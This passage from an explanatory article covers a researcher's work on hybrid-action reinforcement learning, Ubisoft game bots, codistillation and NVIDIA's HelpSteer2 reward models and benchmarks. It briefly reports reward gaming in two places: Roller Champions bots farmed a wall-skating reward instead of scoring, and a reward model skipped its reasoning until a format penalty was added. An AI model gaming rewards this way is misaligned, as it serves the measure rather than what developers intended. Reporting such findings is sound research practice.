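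Other researchers have made some use of the method. *A further exploration of deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Action Space* (2022) cites it and applies hybrid SAC to several agents acting together. But *Learning to build covering structures with continuous adjustments* (2026) still describes SAC as "not yet extended to mixed action sets" and introduces its own hybrid version.

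### Prototypes and production at Ubisoft

Ubisoft's list of La Forge presentations includes four by Delalleau from 2017 to 2019, two of them with Adrien Logut, another author of the Hybrid SAC paper. A 2018 talk presented case studies from the sword-fighting game For Honor and the open-world hacking game Watch Dogs 2. The titles of two other talks, from 2017 and 2019, refer to reinforcement learning "as a production tool" and "in production". This suggests that developers tried the methods on real games. But a production tool could be a bot that tests a game before release, and the titles don't show that either game shipped with a trained character.

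The evidence for practical use is better for Roller Champions, Ubisoft's three-against-three ball game on roller skates. Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, trained bots to replace players who lost their connection and to act as opponents in a practice mode. Delalleau wasn't an author of this paper, but Eloi Alonso and Maxim Peter, who had worked on Hybrid SAC, were. The bots used a different algorithm, with discrete actions only, so they aren't evidence that Hybrid SAC reached players.

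Training new bots after a change to the game took one to four days, and the game could run at its normal 30 frames per second with bots in every position. Part of the speed came from replacing ordinary map directions with choices such as "clockwise", "ball" and "goal". The bots also helped reveal problems in the game. Early versions always skated close together, which led the team to suspect that the speed bonus for following another skater was too large, and the developers later reduced it.

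Rewards for specific behaviours worked badly. When the team gave the ball carrier a tiny reward for skating on the walls, the bots collected it and stopped trying to score. When the team rewarded only progress and goals, the bots learned to use the walls anyway.

The paper describes bots built for Roller Champions before the game's release, which Ubisoft planned for early 2021. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) reports that the developers integrated such bots into the game, but its technical details match those in the 2020 paper and may come from it.

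### Facebook and Meta

At Facebook, Delalleau was second of six authors on a 2020 paper by Sodhani and colleagues about codistillation, a way to reduce communication when training a network on many processors. Normally the processors exchange information about every parameter after every step. In codistillation, separate groups of processors train their own copies of the network. Each copy learns from the data, with an extra penalty for disagreeing with the other copy's predictions, so the copies can share predictions instead of parameters. For a standard image-recognition network, this reduced the data each processor sent per step from about 1.6 billion bits to about 1 million.

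With two copies, accuracy stayed at about 76 per cent on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test. The team had to relax other controls on overfitting as training went on, because the penalty for disagreement already reduced overfitting. Four copies were no better than two on ImageNet, though they helped somewhat on a translation task.

The 2023 paper by Chitnis and colleagues dealt with long tasks in which the reward comes only at the end and the system must learn from a fixed set of recordings. Their method, IQL-TD-MPC, trains a "Manager" to plan several steps at a time and pass a rough subgoal to a "Worker", which chooses the individual actions. Like the matchmakers, a planner may choose plans that its model overrates. The Manager therefore considers only plans drawn from a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour, with more weight on the actions that seemed to work best.

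The main test was to guide a simulated four-legged robot through a maze, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Four existing algorithms scored at or near zero on the medium and large mazes. According to the abstract, adding the Manager raised their average above 40, but the sixteen scores in the results table average about 35. That is still a large improvement, and the Workers tested with random numbers in place of the subgoals showed no such gain. On a simulated running task, which depends more on fine control than on long-term planning, the Manager usually lowered the score, in one case from 90 to 45.

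## HelpSteer2 and reward models at NVIDIA, from 2023

HelpSteer2, which the NVIDIA team released in June 2024, was its second public dataset of human judgements for training reward models.

### How the team collected HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues took over 95 per cent of their prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. To avoid licensing problems, they kept only what the users had typed. They removed non-English prompts and those containing code, because the annotators couldn't be expected to judge them. They sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them, with extra weight on the most complex prompts. About 29 per cent were conversations of several turns, for which an NVIDIA model wrote the missing replies.

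Each prompt then got two responses from different sources. About 86 per cent of the responses came from NVIDIA's models, 8 per cent from the open model Mixtral and 6 per cent from people.

The data-labelling company Scale AI supplied about 1,000 annotators in the United States. At least three of them rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most and released their rounded average. For example, if five people gave 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, the team kept 3, 3 and 4 and released a rating of 3.

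The team measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. This version squares the gaps between ratings, so a 4-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a 1-point one. Agreement on helpfulness began at 0.465 and reached 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, Scale AI removed unreliable annotators, and only the three closest ratings remained. The team then dropped the prompts whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points, about 10 per cent of the samples, which raised agreement to 0.791. Altogether, the team discarded about half of the annotations, leaving 10,681 prompts and 21,362 responses.

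Part of this improvement is automatic, since keeping the most similar ratings raises agreement even if nobody's judgement gets better.

### What the disagreements were about

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that annotators may disagree because their tastes differ, not only because they misunderstand the task. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined this using the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those for the dropped samples. Delalleau is the fifth of its nine authors, and the first author was at New York University.

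They treated the difference between a person's two helpfulness ratings as that person's preference. In 24 per cent of pairs, annotators preferred different responses, not counting pairs where every preference was slight. The filter had removed only about 10 per cent of samples, so most of these pairs must have stayed in the released data, where the disagreement isn't visible because the ratings were averaged.

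The researchers then sorted a sample of the divided pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. In HelpSteer2, verbosity played a part in 44 per cent, format in 32 per cent, errors in 24 per cent, and ambiguous prompts and aesthetic taste in 22 per cent each. One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable, and averaging the ratings doesn't reveal which one a particular user wants.

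Ordinary reward models don't detect when annotators disagree about which response is better. A regression model trained on the combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when some annotators strongly preferred one response and some the other. Training on every individual rating didn't help the model distinguish these two kinds of pairs, so keeping the dropped samples wouldn't have solved the problem by itself.

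Zhang and colleagues had more success with a model that predicts the probability of each possible rating and flags a response as divisive if the lowest and highest ratings both look likely. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5, this model scored 0.65 at detecting divided pairs, while ordinary models scored 0.48 to 0.49. Its detection was still unreliable, and it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary models at picking the preferred response.

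### From five scores to one

The HelpSteer2 reward model is a language model with one added layer. After the model has read the prompt and the response, this layer turns its internal representation of the final token into five numbers, one for each attribute. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted scores $\hat s_k$ and the human ratings $s_k$:

$$L = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(\hat s_k - s_k)^2.$$

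The team argued that a separate verbosity score makes the model less likely to score a response higher just because it is long. The data also reduce this risk, because the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is 0.06 in HelpSteer2, compared with 0.26 in the first HelpSteer.

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the team combined three of the scores:

$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

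Suppose the model scores the two explanations of the blue sky for a six-year-old as follows.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sunlight bouncing around | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.61 |
| B, the scattering equation | 1.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 5.52 |

B gains 0.56 points over A for correctness but loses 1.56 for helpfulness, so A scores higher. Complexity and verbosity don't affect the score. The team chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on prompts from RewardBench, its main test of reward models, so RewardBench is not a fully independent check of this formula.

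### Comparing scores across prompts

Wang and colleagues also claimed that scores learned from ratings are comparable across prompts. Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than one that scores 2 on another. A regression model is trained to match the ratings themselves, which should keep its scores on one scale. If the claim is right, a developer can filter a large dataset by keeping every response that scores above, say, 3.

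Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied this kind of filtering. They measured the share of variation in scores that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. For the human helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, the share was effectively zero (0.02 in the training data and −0.01 in the validation data), so the ratings give little sign that some prompts had better responses overall than others. For Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a later NVIDIA model, the share was 0.27 on the validation data, which means the model scored the responses to some prompts higher as a group.

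NVIDIA trained that model on both ratings and preferences, so the result doesn't directly test the claim about regression. URM, which another group trained on ratings that included HelpSteer2, is a closer test. Its share was 0.34, so training on ratings evidently doesn't guarantee a common scale.

But regression worked better for filtering. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs using each method, then had them select the top 30 per cent of responses from a pool covering many prompts. Human ratings of the regression models' selections averaged 0.18 points higher on the 0-to-4 scale. Yet the two kinds of model ranked responses to a single prompt almost equally well, with accuracies of 68 and 67 per cent. This supports using regression models to filter data, even if a score of 3 doesn't mean quite the same thing on every prompt.

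### RewardBench then and now

RewardBench has 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better response higher, so guessing gives about 50 per cent. The overall result is the average of the scores in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

The most informative comparison in the HelpSteer2 paper pairs one language model, Llama 3 70B, with each of four datasets that companies may use freely. Two of these, Open Assistant and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, are older public collections.

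| Training data | Overall, % | Hard chat, % |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 80.3 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 54.6 |
| First HelpSteer | 66.1 | 59.7 |

With HelpSteer2 and the larger Nemotron-4 340B, the team scored 92.0 per cent, the best result on the public leaderboard as of 12 June 2024. That score excludes an optional category based on older preference datasets, where the model scored 67.4 per cent and a Cohere model scored 78.2. The team said this was probably because competing models had trained on data from the same sources.

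These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists a RewardBench score of 92.5 per cent for a reward model about a fortieth the size of the 340B model. On RM-Bench, a newer test of whether reward models detect subtle errors and resist superficial style, it lists 52.5 per cent for the HelpSteer2-trained Llama model, hardly better than guessing, and 69.5 per cent for the 340B model.

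By 2026 researchers were using both RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2. Both tests compare responses to the same prompt, so neither measures how well a model filters across prompts. In the Poolwise experiments, the model with the highest RewardBench accuracy made selections with average ratings at least 0.04 points below the best filter's.

### Training language models with the scores

The team used its Llama 3 70B reward model to improve a chat model of the same size in three ways.

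- In iterative DPO (direct preference optimisation), the chat model writes ten responses to each prompt and the reward model identifies the best and the worst. Training then makes the best more likely relative to the worst.
- In PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the goodness score serves as the reward.
- In SteerLM 2.0, the team's new method, the chat model learns to produce responses with requested scores, such as 4 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity.

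SteerLM 2.0 uses Bayes' rule to set a target for how often the model should write response $y$ to prompt $x$ when the requested scores are $a$:

$$P(y|a,x) \propto P(a|x,y)\,P(y|x).$$

Suppose the model normally writes response A 60 per cent of the time and response B 40 per cent. The reward model estimates that A has a 0.2 chance of earning the requested scores and B a 0.6 chance. Multiplying the two probabilities for each response gives 0.12 for A and 0.24 for B, so the target is to write A a third of the time and B two-thirds.

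Higher is better on all four tests below.

| Model | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.96 | 0.6025 | 32.87 | 39.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.6328 | 29.17 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.5629 | 33.17 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.5913 | 29.93 | 39.1 |
| Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8.16 | 0.6181 | 34.40 | 41.1 |

No method improved the results on every test. PPO lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, from 0.6025 to 0.5629, and its gains on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard were well within the margins of error. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had lost some of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, the format of this TruthfulQA test, because HelpSteer2 had too few of them.

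The team also reported that its models matched or exceeded Llama 3 70B Instruct, which Meta had trained on about 10 million examples, on each of four tests. That is true only if a different model can be counted for each test, because no single model matched Meta's on all four.

### Ratings compared with preferences

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (October 2024), Wang and colleagues released preference judgements on the same prompts and responses. After rating both responses, the annotators had also chosen the better one, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They couldn't declare a tie. The team again removed samples on which annotators disagreed widely, along with the 22 per cent of samples whose preferences averaged roughly zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

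The preferences add information to the helpfulness ratings. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases.

Because the prompts and responses were the same, the team could compare regression with Bradley-Terry training fairly. It tried three Bradley-Terry losses, where $\Delta$ is the preferred response's score minus the other's, $\sigma(\Delta)$ is the Bradley-Terry chance that people prefer it, and $m$ is the strength of the preference from 1 to 3:

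$$-\ln\sigma(\Delta), \qquad -\ln\sigma(\Delta-m), \qquad -m\ln\sigma(\Delta).$$

The regular loss, on the left, doesn't account for how strongly annotators preferred one response. The margin loss, in the middle, requires a wider gap between the scores when the preference is stronger, while the scaled loss gives that pair more weight. If the gap $\Delta$ is 1 and the annotators called the preferred response much better, the three losses are 0.31, 2.13 and 0.94.

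| Training method | RewardBench, % |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, regular | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The best version of each method did about equally well, and using one after the other did better. Extrapolation moves the model's weights further in the direction the second stage moved them. The team tried 28 extrapolation settings, so some of the final 0.4-point gain may be luck.

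The final model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, ranked first among more than 140 on 1 October 2024, just ahead of a Skywork model, which scored 93.8 per cent. On hard chat, it scored 85.7 and the Skywork model 91.4. Almost all of this gap came from items where GPT-4 had decided which response was better. On items with human labels, the two models differed by at most 2.2 points. Skywork's training data included GPT-4 judgements, so its model may partly have learned to match them.

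The team then used the new reward model to train Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each prompt, the language model generated four responses, and training compared each one's reward with the average of the other three. The model's Arena Hard score rose from 55.7 to 85.0, above GPT-4o at 79.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 79.2. Training with the PPO algorithm and the same reward model raised the score to only 58.6. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which is generally considered weaker than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the team warned that it might not judge such strong models well.

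### A reward model that reads twice

The annotators' written explanations were less useful in 2024. A model trained to write a justification before naming the better response scored 88.1 per cent on RewardBench, while one trained only to name it scored 90.0 per cent. Wang and colleagues cautioned that a larger or more structured dataset might give a different result.

A year later, Jiao and colleagues made written judgements work much better, with Delalleau as last author. They trained the model by reinforcement learning instead of having it imitate human explanations. They thought existing reward models spread their attention over too many criteria, so they split the judgement into two turns:

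1. The model reads the prompt and both responses, picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems.
2. It rereads the responses with those problems in mind and names the better one.

In training, the model writes several judgements of each pair. A correct verdict gets a reward of 0, a wrong one −10, and one in the wrong format −100. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of four judgements are right and the fourth is wrong, the average is −2.5 and the standard deviation 4.33. The right ones get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so training makes the right ones more likely. Without the format penalty, the model learned to skip the reasoning and give only an answer.

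The training data combined HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's next preference dataset, with other datasets that included code and mathematics. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 92.1 per cent on RewardBench, 85.9 on RM-Bench and 74.7 on RMB, another newer test. Its average of 84.2 was the highest in the paper's comparison, ahead of a 32-billion-parameter competitor at 81.7. However, a conventional model had the highest RewardBench score, 95.1.

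The models in that comparison differ in training data and starting point as well as method, so tests on the team's own model are better evidence that the two turns help. Removing the second turn lowered the RMB score by 3.7 points, and keeping it but omitting the choice of criteria lowered scores by up to 2.8 points. Adding a third or fourth turn also made the results worse, possibly because the model began to find errors that weren't there.

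The new model is slower than a conventional reward model. Its 8-billion-parameter version takes 9.5 seconds per comparison, while a conventional 70-billion-parameter reward model takes 0.25 seconds to score. Jiao and colleagues argued that this matters less when scoring runs in parallel with the rest of training. The new model also picks the better response without scoring each one, so it can't replace a regression model for filtering data by a score threshold.
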